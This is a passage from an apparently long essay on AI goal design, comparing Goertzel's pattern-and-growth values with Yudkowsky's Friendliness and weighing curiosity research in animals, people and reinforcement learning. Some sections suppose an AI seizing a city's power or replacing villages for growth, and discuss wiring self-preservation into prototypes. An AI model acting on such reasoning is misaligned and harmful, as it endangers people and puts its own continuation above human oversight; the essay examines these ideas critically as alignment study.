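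Values follow the same arrangement, with basic values near the top and derived values below them. For instance, nearly all humans value human life, but different cultures have derived very different rules about capital punishment from that value. For an AI, the basic value might be life in general. "Value human life" would then be one derived rule among many, with about the same status as "value cows" has for us. Yudkowsky had put a rather concrete value, being good to humans, above abstract ones such as creating new ideas. Goertzel thought the abstract values should be above the concrete one.

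He divided the values he wanted an AI to have into Easy and Hard, by how easily he thought a programmer could wire them in. The Easy ones were creating new patterns, having a diverse stock of patterns, preserving old patterns that had proved valuable, and keeping the system itself healthy. The Hard ones, which Philip Sutton quoted in *I've just read Ben's article*, were preserving life, making other intelligent or living systems happy, and valuing human happiness and existence.

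The Easy values are easy because a program can measure them. A pattern is, roughly, a regularity that allows a shorter description. A list of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1 contains a pattern, because "repeat 01 five hundred times" describes the whole list. A program needs no knowledge of people to count the patterns it has found, check which are new and calculate how much they differ.

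Nobody can write a similar calculation for life or happiness. Goertzel thought that an AI would have to form those concepts through experience. Humans do so with the help of a lot of inherited brain circuitry, such as the circuits that recognise faces. By the time an AI had formed them, its mind would probably be so complex that its makers would find it very hard to adjust.

Goertzel's Novamente system had an object called the PleasureNode, loosely equivalent to the signals that produce pleasure in a human brain. The system's simplest goal was to raise the node's satisfaction, which went up when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them or preserved valuable old ones. If Novamente found an unknown regularity in a century of weather records, the node's satisfaction would rise at once, whether or not the discovery ever saved a farmer's crop. Novamente valued patterns as a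 way of raising that satisfaction, but it did not need to predict any benefit to people.

The Hard values needed another method. Programmers could wait until Novamente had its own concept of human happiness and then link it to the PleasureNode. But Novamente spread each concept across many small parts, so the programmers would have trouble finding it, and making the link might alter the concept. Goertzel also expected the system to undo such changes as it rewrote itself.

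Goertzel preferred training. A teacher would have a control that directly raised the node's satisfaction, and would use it when Novamente was with happy people, until the system learned that they were valuable. This would work much better once Novamente could see and hear well enough to tell when a person was happy, but Goertzel was putting that work off for at least a couple of years. Novamente would therefore take pleasure in patterns well before it could learn to care about people.

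Sutton agreed that the more general concepts should be at the top, but he wanted programmers to find a way to wire in the critical ethical goals before they launched an AI into the world. He argued that early wiring affects how a mind develops, so its effects may persist even after the AI has removed the wiring. If he was right, the order of the steps in Goertzel's plan mattered, because an AI that spent its early life enjoying patterns might develop a mind organised around them before its teachers taught it to care about people.

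### Why abstract values might last

Goertzel expected the Easy values to survive repeated self-modification better than the Hard ones, and the Hard ones to survive better than narrow rules such as "be good to humans". He thought the dual network was an attractor, a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. He therefore expected that an AI with Friendliness at the top would sooner or later rearrange its values into a dual network, causing "a total upheaval". An AI that already had abstract values at the top would not need to rearrange them. He also thought that a radically nonhuman mind would find a special concern for humans unnatural, and he argued separately that small errors in the AI's idea of Friendliness might accumulate.

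Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel had confused two kinds of structure. Categories run from the general to the particular, as from animal to dog to one particular spaniel. Goals and subgoals depend on which events lead to which others. The two structures need not match. A doctor may study organic chemistry, a very abstract subject, for the concrete purpose of getting one patient out of bed.

He added that goals tend to concern what psychologists call basic-level categories, the most abstract categories that we can still picture and handle with the same movements. We can picture a chair, for example, but not furniture in general. Yudkowsky thought that much of Friendliness was at this level for humans and could become so for an AI. Even if it did not, he saw no great difficulty in keeping an abstract goal stable, provided the AI connected it to concrete cases and kept getting feedback, if only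 from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

Goertzel's own examples of basic human values support Yudkowsky's position. They include protecting children and valuing oneself extremely highly, neither of which is very abstract. If the human mind is a dual network, it has kept some quite specific concerns near the top for a long time. But humans haven't been able to rewrite their own brains, so we can infer little from this about what a seed AI would keep. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 3 May 2002, Goertzel warned that intuitions about the stability of complex systems were very likely to be wrong, and that both sides were offering only heuristic arguments.

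### From new patterns to joyous growth

Two years later, Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, asked what values should guide a world in which technology had changed the nature of life and mind. He considered maximising happiness, but worried that this might produce a universe that was a single wave of bliss, without thought or life. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. An AI that followed this Principle of Joyous Growth would value new patterns for their own sake alongside happiness, and would have to weigh the two against each other when they conflicted.

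Goertzel also wanted to build growth into the AI's thinking. Novamente would reward its concept-forming processes for concepts that contained a lot of new pattern and tended to make the system happy. It could similarly reward its reasoning processes for finding surprising relationships. This is close to Gingell's loop, in which a thinker likes good ideas and discards bad ones. A designer who used novelty only to sort ideas could let the AI drop the reward when it stopped helping. But Goertzel saw the reward as an expression of one of the AI's highest principles, so the AI could not drop it without giving up part of its ethics.

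By 2012 Goertzel had moved some way towards Yudkowsky. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recommended giving an AI one or more fairly stable top goals, chosen to be Friendly to humans, and letting it derive subgoals from them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can think about a wide range of subjects, as people can.) But they said one of the top goals should be to understand the others better, so at least this kind of learning would not be a mere subgoal.

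Goertzel and Pitt also allowed for "spontaneous" activity that serves no explicit goal, especially when the AI cannot find a way to reach one. The AI could still check that such activity was unlikely to do harm. Their OpenCog software controlled characters in a virtual world, and some of the characters had a demand for "certainty" that encouraged them to explore the unknown. Other demands concerned energy and company. Goertzel and Pitt had not chosen these demands to promote Friendliness, and were still trying to understand how the demands affected one another.

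Goertzel's more recent work again gives growth a larger role. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes every open-endedly intelligent system as balancing two drives. Individuation keeps the system alive and recognisably itself, while self-transcendence leads it to grow into forms its earlier self could not have understood. The paper proposes metagoals, goals about how a system's goals may change. Some would keep the top goals fixed as the system improved itself, and others would let them evolve at a controlled pace.

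*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) includes the same pair of drives in applying a framework called MetaMo to conversational agents. It treats individuation and transcendence as "overgoals" that sit above an agent's ordinary goals. Transcendence strengthens the settings that make the agent explore, while individuation strengthens those that make it cautious, especially near safety limits. Such an agent's urge to explore does not depend on calculating that exploration will help the user. The framework treats the tension between the overgoals as desirable, so it does not permanently rank either safety or growth above the other.

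Goertzel took a similar view in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accused Yudkowsky of treating intelligence as pure mathematical optimisation. Goertzel prefers to think of advanced AIs as living, self-organising systems that seek both survival and self-transcendence.

### The people in the way

Suppose a city's electricity could run computers that produce ten times as many new patterns as the city's inhabitants do. An AI that values new patterns for themselves has a reason to take the electricity. If it also values old patterns, it has some reason to keep a detailed record of the inhabitants, but it could do that without keeping them alive. An AI that valued discovery in general would also never finish, unlike Minsky's machine, which had only one conjecture to settle.

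Goertzel saw the problem and warned in 2002 that a system unable to recognise happiness might become superhumanly intelligent while pursuing only things like mathematics and the analysis of astronomical data. In 2004 he wrote that Joyous Growth was "definitely not Friendly" in Yudkowsky's sense. It would allow an AI to destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with "better" ones, provided it did so painlessly. He therefore added choice as a third value and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. The AI would then have to count the victims' lack of consent against such a plan.

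But if an AI only has to weigh a value against others, the others can outweigh it. Suppose that replacing a village would add 100 units of growth but remove 20 units of happiness and 50 of choice. The AI would replace the village. Goertzel accepted that free choice was not an absolute commandment, and that when two beings' wills conflict, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. If one of them is a superintelligence, its choice will often meet that test. Goertzel also doubted that anyone could guarantee all humans the freedom to go on living as they do now.

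His main answer was compassion, which he described as feeling indirectly what others feel. In 2004 he argued that compassion did not need to be one of the highest principles because it would follow from them. Beings that want joy and growth will be good to one another, since this is generally an effective way to get others to contribute. Similarly, he thought members of small tribes improve their own chances of survival by keeping their neighbours alive and healthy. In *Universal Ethics* he went further and argued that compassion is a natural and inevitable part of the universe, because of a general property he called "continuous pattern-sympathy".

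Yudkowsky had derived learning from concern for people. Goertzel's argument from joy and growth does the reverse and makes kindness a means to an end, because it derives concern for people partly from a love of growth. Such kindness ends when it stops being useful. Members of a tribe need each other, but an AI that could create more patterns without us would not need us. Goertzel claimed only that the logic led to moderate compassion, and he found it harder to see how compassion would evolve in a large modern society.

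As a different kind of evidence, Goertzel wrote in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend compassion more broadly than most other mammals. But these animals evolved to care for their young, and many of them to live in groups, so their compassion may come from that history and not from their intelligence. An AI would have no such history. Humans also eat cows despite being much more intelligent than they are, and in 2002 Goertzel himself worried that AIs might feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep.

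An AI might also understand people without sympathising with them. In September 2000 Yudkowsky explained that humans need sympathy to understand one another because we rely on built-in neural machinery we don't understand. An AI that modelled us in some other way might predict our suffering accurately without minding it.

Teaching therefore matters a great deal. Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to fit their lessons to the AI's stage of development, starting with practical matters such as sharing and leaving abstract justice until later. They also wanted teachers to explain their judgments and follow their own principles in front of the AI. In the OpenCog project, human players would teach game characters by rewarding or reproaching them, and the characters could also watch how the players treated other people.

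Goertzel had used this idea in his exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. People from the institute had told Goertzel that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be Friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to pick one at random. He wanted to build a mind with Friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like structure, raise it in a caring way and make it part of society. That is a fair answer to the argument about random minds. Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody, at least to his satisfaction, had published a clear, formal argument for the view, common at the institute, that an AI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity.

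However, the objection about people in the way does apply to the mind that Goertzel proposed in 2002, which had a wired-in love of patterns. Teaching would have to give that mind a concern for people strong enough to outweigh its love of patterns when the two conflicted. He also predicted that the concern for people would be less likely to last. He thought that the Hard values had "at least a prayer of survival" if more abstract values supported them, but that support does little to protect people if the abstract values are the ones that put them at risk.

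Goertzel suggested in March 2002 that steady contact with Friendly humans might help, because people who often deal with one another tend to keep the same definitions of concepts. But the AI would have to go on wanting our company, and if its most durable desire was for new patterns, it might want our company only as long as we supplied enough of them.

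## Why people do not treat learning only as a means

Gingell based his claim that every thinker needs curiosity on evidence about people, who do often learn for the sake of learning. A retired doctor may keep reading medical journals, and children take clocks apart with no plan to mend them. Whether an AI must do the same depends largely on why people do it.

### Drives that came before reasoning

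In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation for why human goals are untidy. Natural selection tends to produce a useful behaviour as "independent brainware", a separate piece of mental machinery, even where a general reasoner could have derived the behaviour from its goals. This is because general reasoning evolved late, and animals had to eat, flee and explore long before any of them could work out why they should.

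Yudkowsky illustrated the process with an imaginary adding machine that lives in a world of numbers and seems to be aiming for 67. The obvious design would subtract each number from 67 and add the difference. Selection is more likely to produce a set of separate reflexes, such as adding 5 to 62 and 4 to 63. That machine appears to be aiming for 67 until it meets 61, for which it has no correct reflex yet, and adds 8. If 68 later becomes the best number to reach, the machine that subtracts needs only one change, but the machine with separate reflexes has to change them one by one over many generations. Yudkowsky borrowed the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's description of organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers".

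If you punch a man on the nose, for example, his hands form fists before he has considered whether hitting back would help. The reflex to retaliate was useful to our ancestors because it discouraged the next punch, but it doesn't depend on anyone predicting that. Yudkowsky thought that a young AI that was punched might conclude only that it shouldn't stand there next time. To reinvent retaliation, it would have to work out that the punch was deliberate, that the attacker was something like an opponent at chess, and that hitting back would change how people treated it afterwards. It might then decide not to hit back because that would alarm the onlookers.

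We can explain curiosity in the same way. Suppose one of our ancestors walked over a hill for no particular reason and found a spring. Three years later the river dried up, and the spring saved her children. Selection could favour her liking for new places even if she didn't foresee the drought, as long as people with that liking left slightly more descendants than people without it. Her children inherited the liking but not a reason for it, so they could explore hills with nothing behind them, and their descendants could stay up late doing crosswords.

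*Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023) similarly suggests that animals first evolved a drive to acquire useful information, and that this drive may have led them to seek knowledge that has no use. We can't observe this history directly, but if curiosity is older than general reasoning, we should expect to find some form of it in animals that reason much less than we do.

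### Friendliness as a means to survival

On 1 October 2000, Samantha Atkins, another member of the Extropians list, objected to Yudkowsky's reply to Emlyn. Atkins wrote that friendliness is usually "a subgoal to things like survival for most living things", and that a top-level goal of Friendliness would get most creatures killed. Living things are also not built around one top goal, so Atkins doubted that anyone could be sure such a design would hold or that the result would be viable.

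Atkins's account of nature reverses Yudkowsky's ordering, in which staying alive is valuable because it helps the AI to be Friendly. Atkins treats being friendly as valuable because it helps an animal to stay alive. For instance, wolves that cooperate can bring down larger prey.

But the evolutionary account suggests that Atkins described what friendliness is for, which may differ from what a friendly creature wants. A woman who sits up all night with a sick friend is probably not calculating her chances of survival. Friendliness may have spread because it helped our ancestors survive and raise children, but they passed on affection, which people feel for its own sake. Calling her kindness a subgoal of survival is like calling curiosity a subgoal of finding springs. In both cases the benefit explains why the feeling exists, but a person can have the feeling without aiming at the benefit.

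The prediction that a purely friendly creature would be killed is more plausible, at least for animals that have to compete with less friendly ones. An AI in a similar contest might also be harmed by its kindness. But an AI that wanted only to help people would still have a reason to protect itself, since it couldn't help anyone if it were destroyed. Atkins was right that no animal shows Friendliness working as a single top goal, so Yudkowsky's design has no natural precedent. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the design is impossible.

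### How a means becomes an end

People also acquire new ends within a single lifetime. John Stuart Mill described how this happens in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill believed that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people seem to want money and virtue for their own sake. He observed that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, except for what it can buy. Yet many people come to want to own it more than to spend it, and their desire for it may keep growing while their desire for the things it buys fades.

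Mill explained this by association. Money comes with so many pleasures that people come to enjoy having it for its own sake, and it becomes part of their happiness instead of a means to it. He thought people could come to love virtue in the same way. He much preferred that result because people who love virtue are a blessing to others, whereas the love of money may well lead people to do harm.

Yudkowsky warned designers against this process, which would keep his noise-seeking AI flashing its monitor for no purpose. Mill's miser may be making a similar mistake. But Mill's example of virtue suggests that the process can also benefit people. Someone who loves honesty for its own sake will tell the truth even when she can't see how it would help.

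The American psychologist Gordon Allport made this kind of change central to his theory of personality. In 1937 he called it the functional autonomy of motives, meaning that a motive can outlast its original reason. One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker with no need to sail. Another is a student who takes a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. Similarly, a doctor who starts studying only for her patients could come to love medicine.

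Allport's phrase describes the change but doesn't explain when it will happen. Many people drive to work for thirty years and never miss the drive after they retire. Repetition can make us forget why we do something without making us love it. Yudkowsky noted that getting into the car becomes a reflex, and that we think of it as a step towards work only when something goes wrong, such as losing the keys.

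Yudkowsky also gave a reason why people may do better by treating some means as if they were ends. If breaking an oath would make sense in 1 per cent of cases, a person who allows for those cases might lose half of her resolve, because she knows that she will break the oath under enough pressure. She would do better to swear without exceptions and be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Likewise, a student who asks every evening whether tonight's chapter will ever help a patient will often conclude that it probably won't. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning might apply only partly to AIs, or not at all. An AI that could recognise the exceptions without losing any resolve would not need to ignore them.

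*Multiple types of motives don't multiply the motivation of West Point cadets* (Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) suggests that human motives can also interfere with each other. The researchers used the ratings that more than 10,000 cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, had given to various reasons for attending. Some reasons were internal to military service, such as wanting to train as an army leader. Others were instrumental, such as wanting a good job later in life. The researchers then looked at whether the cadets became officers, stayed beyond the minimum term and won early promotion.

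Cadets with strong internal motives tended to do better on all three measures. But those who also had strong instrumental motives for joining had less of an advantage and tended to persist less. Yudkowsky's arithmetic doesn't predict this, because it adds up the benefits of an action. If a course of study is worth 6 units because it will help one patient and 4 because it will help another, it is worth 10 in total, and a further benefit can only raise the figure.

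The study did not assign motives to people at random, so the cadets who wanted a good job may have differed in other ways, such as having better offers outside the army. It was also about careers rather than curiosity, but it still gives us a reason to doubt that people add up the benefits of an activity as a cleanly causal goal system would. For example, telling a curious pupil that chemistry will also make her rich may not make her any keener to learn it.

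### Paying for information that cannot help

In everyday life it is hard to tell whether someone wants knowledge for itself, because almost any fact might turn out to be useful. Experimenters avoid this problem by offering information that cannot affect the reward anyone receives. A learner who cared only about the reward would have no reason to prefer this information and would never give up anything to get it.

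Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, offered such a choice to two monkeys. Each monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later received a large or small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One colour produced a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other produced a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other nearly always did.

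The monkeys might have been using the symbol to get ready to drink, perhaps by tensing their cheeks. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which every trial ended with an informative symbol, so the monkeys could choose only whether to learn the answer immediately or later. They still preferred to learn it immediately, and when the colours swapped meanings, they switched their choice to match. The researchers also recorded the activity of 47 neurons thought to release dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn what to seek. Many of the neurons that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information.

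These monkeys gave up no water, because both colours offered the same reward. In later experiments at the University of Rochester, monkeys would accept a gamble with up to 25 per cent less water if it let them find out the result early.

People also pay to learn a result early. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested 80 people in two experiments. In each round, a person had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing, and had to wait while five cards turned over. The person could choose cards whose colours gradually revealed the result or cards whose colours meant nothing. The revealing cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only from a win. At the highest price, choosing them lowered the average return from 10 cents to 7.5.

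People chose the revealing cards well over half the time when they were free and less often as the price rose, but some still paid 5 cents. Overall, people gave up 2.87 per cent of their available winnings in the first experiment and 2.75 per cent in the second. Someone who always chose the revealing cards would have given up 11.25 per cent, if the four prices came up equally often. So the participants wanted to know, but most of them took the cost into account.

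*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 565 people chose between gambles with different possible payouts. Some gambles revealed their result early, and the researchers made clear to participants that they could not use this information. People chose the informative gamble 69 per cent of the time. On average, they treated the information as worth 1 cent, or 17 per cent of what a typical gamble paid. Four monkeys played a similar game for juice, and one that the researchers used as an example would give up 16 per cent. These percentages are higher than Bennett's partly because they measure how much the information was worth to the players, whereas Bennett's measure how much people actually gave up.

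People would pay 1.06 cents to learn an uncertain result, but they would also pay 0.72 cents when the result was already certain, which makes the human figure harder to interpret. Only about a third of a cent seems to have depended on the uncertainty. The researchers suggested that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts. A questionnaire indicated that the effect was not simply due to people misunderstanding the game.

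Mice are a better test of whether the preference is older than human reasoning. In a revised version of the mouse study, *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex*, Bussell and colleagues trained thirsty mice to put their noses into one of two ports. Each port gave water on a quarter of the trials, after a ten-second wait, but only one port released smells that signalled whether water was coming. The 36 mice chose this informative port 78 per cent of the time, and they still preferred it when the ports changed sides. Six of them were also tested with less water at the informative port, and they valued the information at 4 to 6 microlitres of water. In the earlier version of the paper, Bussell and colleagues put this at more than half of the water a mouse expected.

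A mouse that learned no water was coming usually left the port, so the information might have helped it avoid a pointless wait. The researchers tested this with eight mice, using a version of the task in which every trial included a late warning of the result. These mice tended to leave both ports during the wait, but they still chose the informative one 81 per cent of the time. The study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in July 2026. Jennifer Bussell, who led it, said in *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) that the team had struggled for a long time to find a version of the task that would work. That may only mean that it is hard to teach mice about a gamble, but the preference may also depend on the details of the task.

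### What the buyers wanted

The experiments are strong evidence that people and animals will give something up for information that brings them no more money, juice or water. It is less clear that they want the information for its own sake. Bennett and colleagues found that a model in which people disliked prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 people in their first experiment better than a model in which people cared only about winnings. People may therefore have paid for the information as a means to relieve suspense. The mice also cared less about information when the researchers shortened the wait.

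Other explanations appeal to pleasure. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes a proposal by Iigaya and colleagues that animals savour an expected win and dread an expected loss. Early news could strengthen those feelings, so an animal might seek it even if the information had no value of its own. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) concludes that monkeys look for cues partly to reduce uncertainty and partly because they like the cues that bring good news. Liking a signal because it has often come before a drink is much like the love of money that Mill described. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute also left the explanation open in its summary of the mouse study.

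These explanations differ on what the buyers enjoyed, but in all of them the buyers wanted information without calculating how they would use it. By contrast, a Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's scheme would pay nothing to see a lottery result early if it could not affect the result, unless somebody's happiness depended on the AI knowing it.

We learn much less from the experiments about the desire to create knowledge. Someone who pays to see a lottery result early is like a student who can't bear to wait for her exam marks, but who may have no interest in the subject. Nobody has shown that the same desire could keep a person working for ten years on a theory of the immune system.

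### From people to other minds

Humans, monkeys and mice all seek useless information, but all three are mammals and may have inherited the preference from a common ancestor. They may therefore not be three separate pieces of evidence that any intelligent creature would seek it. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that in monkeys the lateral habenula, an ancient part of the brain, combined the value of information with the value of juice, and that weak electrical currents there altered the monkeys' choices. If mammals share the preference because they share such brain structures, it is weak evidence about a mind without them.

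Bennett's team also described an agent that lacks this preference. Their other model valued information only for the winnings it could bring. It described most people poorly, but it was coherent and would have made more money than they did. A program that plays a lottery is very far from a mind that can do science, so the example shows only that choosing well between options does not in itself require a love of finding out.

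*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives a broader reason not to generalise from humans. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so every part of the human mind had to be useful before general intelligence existed, and the older parts have not had time to adapt to it. Human designers, who can plan ahead, could start with a primitive general intelligence and let it help build the rest. An AI built this way might understand what exploring was for almost from the beginning.

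This argument applies to an AI whose programmers design its goals directly, as Yudkowsky intended. Developers now make most advanced AI systems by training them, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the system has any information about why it does. Such training might produce a liking for novelty much as natural selection did. So developers cannot assume that an AI will have no curiosity, though it need not share ours.

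They also cannot assume that an AI would be better off without it. Yudkowsky warned that anyone who tidies up the design of the human mind should feel "a healthy dose of anxiety" about leaving out something important. He gave the example of the brain's machinery for recognising faces. There is evidence that people also use it to become expert at telling other similar things apart, although it looks like a human speciality that an AI could do without. Curiosity spares a mind with limited computing power from having to calculate what each piece of knowledge is worth, and it might likewise have uses that nobody has noticed. A designer who leaves it out will need something else to serve those purposes.

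## How capable a mind must be to do without built-in curiosity

A Friendly AI could do without built-in curiosity only if it could work out for itself what knowledge was worth. That takes foresight, because the benefits of learning usually come late. A medical student who wants only to cure patients has to study anatomy and biochemistry for several years before she treats anyone. If she could look only a week ahead, studying anatomy would seem a waste of time, and she would do it only if she enjoyed it.

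### Shortcuts for limited minds

Yudkowsky regarded subgoals as a convenience. Someone took the same view in an unsigned message to the Extropians list on 1 October 2000, arguing that people work for money because they "aren't smart enough to consider the high level goals directly". Ideally, an AI would behave as if it had considered every possible action and chosen the one that best served its top-level goal.

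An AI that met this ideal would need no drive to learn. It would consider plans that began with years of study, and would choose one whenever it led to the best outcome. But the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100 million ways to take eight steps, and about as many ways to take 80 steps as there are atoms in the observable universe.

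Goertzel met this problem in practice with self-preservation. In his 2002 essay he argued that an AI should in theory not need self-preservation as a basic value, since it would come to value itself when it saw itself doing good and creative things. But he and his colleagues found that they had to give their early prototypes the goal of keeping themselves healthy. For example, he wrote that a very capable AI could deduce that using up all its memory would be bad for other living beings and for the universe in the long run, but an early system had to know this "automatically and immediately". (A system that tried to deduce it might run out of memory first.) Goertzel thought that designers might be able to remove the goal once the AI had matured, and that only experience would tell.

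He gave no measurements, and staying healthy is different from learning. Still, an AI that can't work out why it should keep some memory free is unlikely to work out why it should study chemistry.

How much foresight would be enough? Suppose an AI can cure one patient a day. If it spent five days training and cured nobody in that time, it could cure three a day from then on. Each morning it picks the plan that cures the most patients within the period it can foresee.

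| Days the AI looks ahead | Patients cured without training | Patients cured if it trains first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 75 |

An AI that looks seven days ahead will never train and will cure 100 patients in 100 days. An AI that looks eight days ahead will train at once and cure 285. The designers could get the same result from the seven-day AI by making it count each day of training as half a patient. Training would then score 8.5 against 7, so the AI would train and afterwards go back to work, because three patients a day are worth more than half of one. The same bonus would make no difference to the AI that looks 30 days ahead.

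But the bonus has to be the right size. If a day of training counted as much as curing four patients, the AI would train forever and cure nobody. How far ahead the AI must look also depends on the task. If the training took ten years instead of five days and still tripled the number of cures, the AI would have to look more than 15 years ahead to see that training leads to more cures.

### A designer's goal and an agent's reward

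This idea has a formal version in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. Designers usually reward exactly what they want. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) instead distinguishes the objective reward, which measures how well the agent serves the designer, from the internal reward, which the agent itself tries to collect.

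An agent's optimal internal reward is the one that produces the highest average objective reward across the environments the agent might face. The designer's own goal is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that goal, but whether it can do better depends on the agent.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had introduced the idea with evolution as the designer. In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes. Food appeared only in closed boxes and escaped unless the animal opened the box and ate at once. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 internal rewards and counted how much the animals ate. The best one penalized a hungry animal by 0.05 at most times but by only 0.01 when a box was half-open, which amounts to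 a slight liking for opening boxes. Animals with this liking played with the boxes for half their lives and were ready when the food arrived, while animals that cared only about eating still had to learn how to use them.

Better reasoning alone would not have helped the animals that cared only about eating, because nothing in the first half of their lives suggested that boxes would ever contain food. The researchers could find the useful reward because they had watched many complete lives, much as natural selection acted over many lifetimes of our ancestors. An AI that understood language could be told the same information, which was the purpose of Yudkowsky's programmer affirmations.

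Sorg and colleagues then varied how far ahead a simulated bird could plan. Its world had nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm waited at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could always see the worm. From the worst position, it had to plan eight steps ahead to reach the next worm. If it planned too few steps, none of its plans included food, and it wandered at random.

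The researchers let the internal reward also include a bonus for doing things the bird had not done lately. The bonus for an action was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* was the number of steps since the bird had last taken that action in that square. An action last taken two steps ago earned 0.5, and one last taken ten steps ago earned 0.9. For each planning depth from zero to nine, they searched for the mix of food and novelty rewards that led the bird to eat the most worms.

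At intermediate planning depths, the novelty bonus helped a great deal, sometimes at least as much as two extra steps of planning. It made a bird that could not plan far enough ahead to reach the worm search the corridors systematically. At a depth of eight or more, the bonus gave no advantage, because a bird that cared only about worms already behaved perfectly. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that agents in general gain less from a separate internal reward as they become less limited.

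This is the closest thing to a proof of concept for the capability threshold. In a world of nine squares, built-in curiosity became useless beyond a specific depth of planning. It was also useless at a planning depth of zero, because a bird that couldn't plan to get either novelty or worms acted at random whatever its reward.

*Strong Mitigation*, a later paper by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, classed results of this kind as "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, because they show only that a helpful reward exists, and someone still has to find it. Trying 54,000 candidate rewards is practical with an animal on a grid, but nobody could do it with a seed AI.

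### A far-sighted planner with a poor model

Looking further ahead is not enough. Sorg and colleagues ran a second experiment in the same three corridors, but this time the bird could see the worm only when they were on the same square. The bird could plan without any practical limit. Its weakness was its model of the world, which included its location but not where it had already looked.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
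|---|---|
| Wants only worms | 0.09 |
| Acts at random | 60 |
| Best mix of worms and novelty | 745 |
| Wants only worms, but remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

The bird that wanted only worms did far worse than one that moved at random. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues found the same pattern over shorter lives, with average totals of 1.1, 60.5 and 408.7 worms for the first three birds. They explained that the bird that wanted only worms got stuck because its model "hallucinated" food in places where it had eaten before. New worms never appeared where the bird had just eaten, so it would never find one by waiting there.

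The last row of the table matters most for a Friendly AI. Like the single-minded bird, the bird in that row had no interest in novelty, yet it did better than the curious one. It kept track of what it did not know, so it could see that an unexplored corridor might contain a worm and that an empty one it had just left could not. The single-minded bird lacked an accurate idea of its own ignorance. A mind that takes its current beliefs for the whole truth will see no reason to check them, however many steps ahead it can plan.

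A limited AI sometimes does better with a built-in drive other than curiosity. In a third experiment, the bird had to cross a grid with a dark room in the middle, where it could not distinguish one square from the next. The most successful internal reward combined a strong dislike of places the bird modelled badly with a much weaker liking for actions it had seldom tried. The bird with this reward went the long way round and ate 0.0896 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best bird that avoided the room. The bird rewarded only for eating worms kept going in and out of the room on the same side and ate only 0.0138 per step. So a designer who decides that a limited AI needs a drive also has to know how it is limited, because the wrong drive could lead it into places it models badly.

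The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had made a similar argument about evolution in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006). They concluded that a creature that fully understood how the world worked would do best to want only as many descendants as possible. Creatures that lack this understanding do better if they also want things like food and sex. A moth flies towards light, presumably because it cannot assess the benefits of meeting the other moths that gather there.

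They also described an argument by the economist Arthur Robson that does not depend on the animal being stupid. An animal that valued only its descendants would have trouble learning which foods were good for it, because it has so few descendants to learn from. If it also values certain nutrients, it gets feedback at every meal. A Friendly AI could have the same difficulty. A discovery in basic biology might save a million lives, but only after 30 years, and an AI that received no other feedback would have very few results from which to learn how to do biology. It would need earlier signs of progress, such as predictions that come true. It could treat those signs as subgoals, provided it understood what they were signs of.

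### When progress looks like failure

Signs of progress can also mislead. The best-known demonstration comes from novelty search, a method that breeds computer programs over many generations. It selects the programs that behave most differently from earlier ones, whereas the usual method selects those that come closest to a goal.

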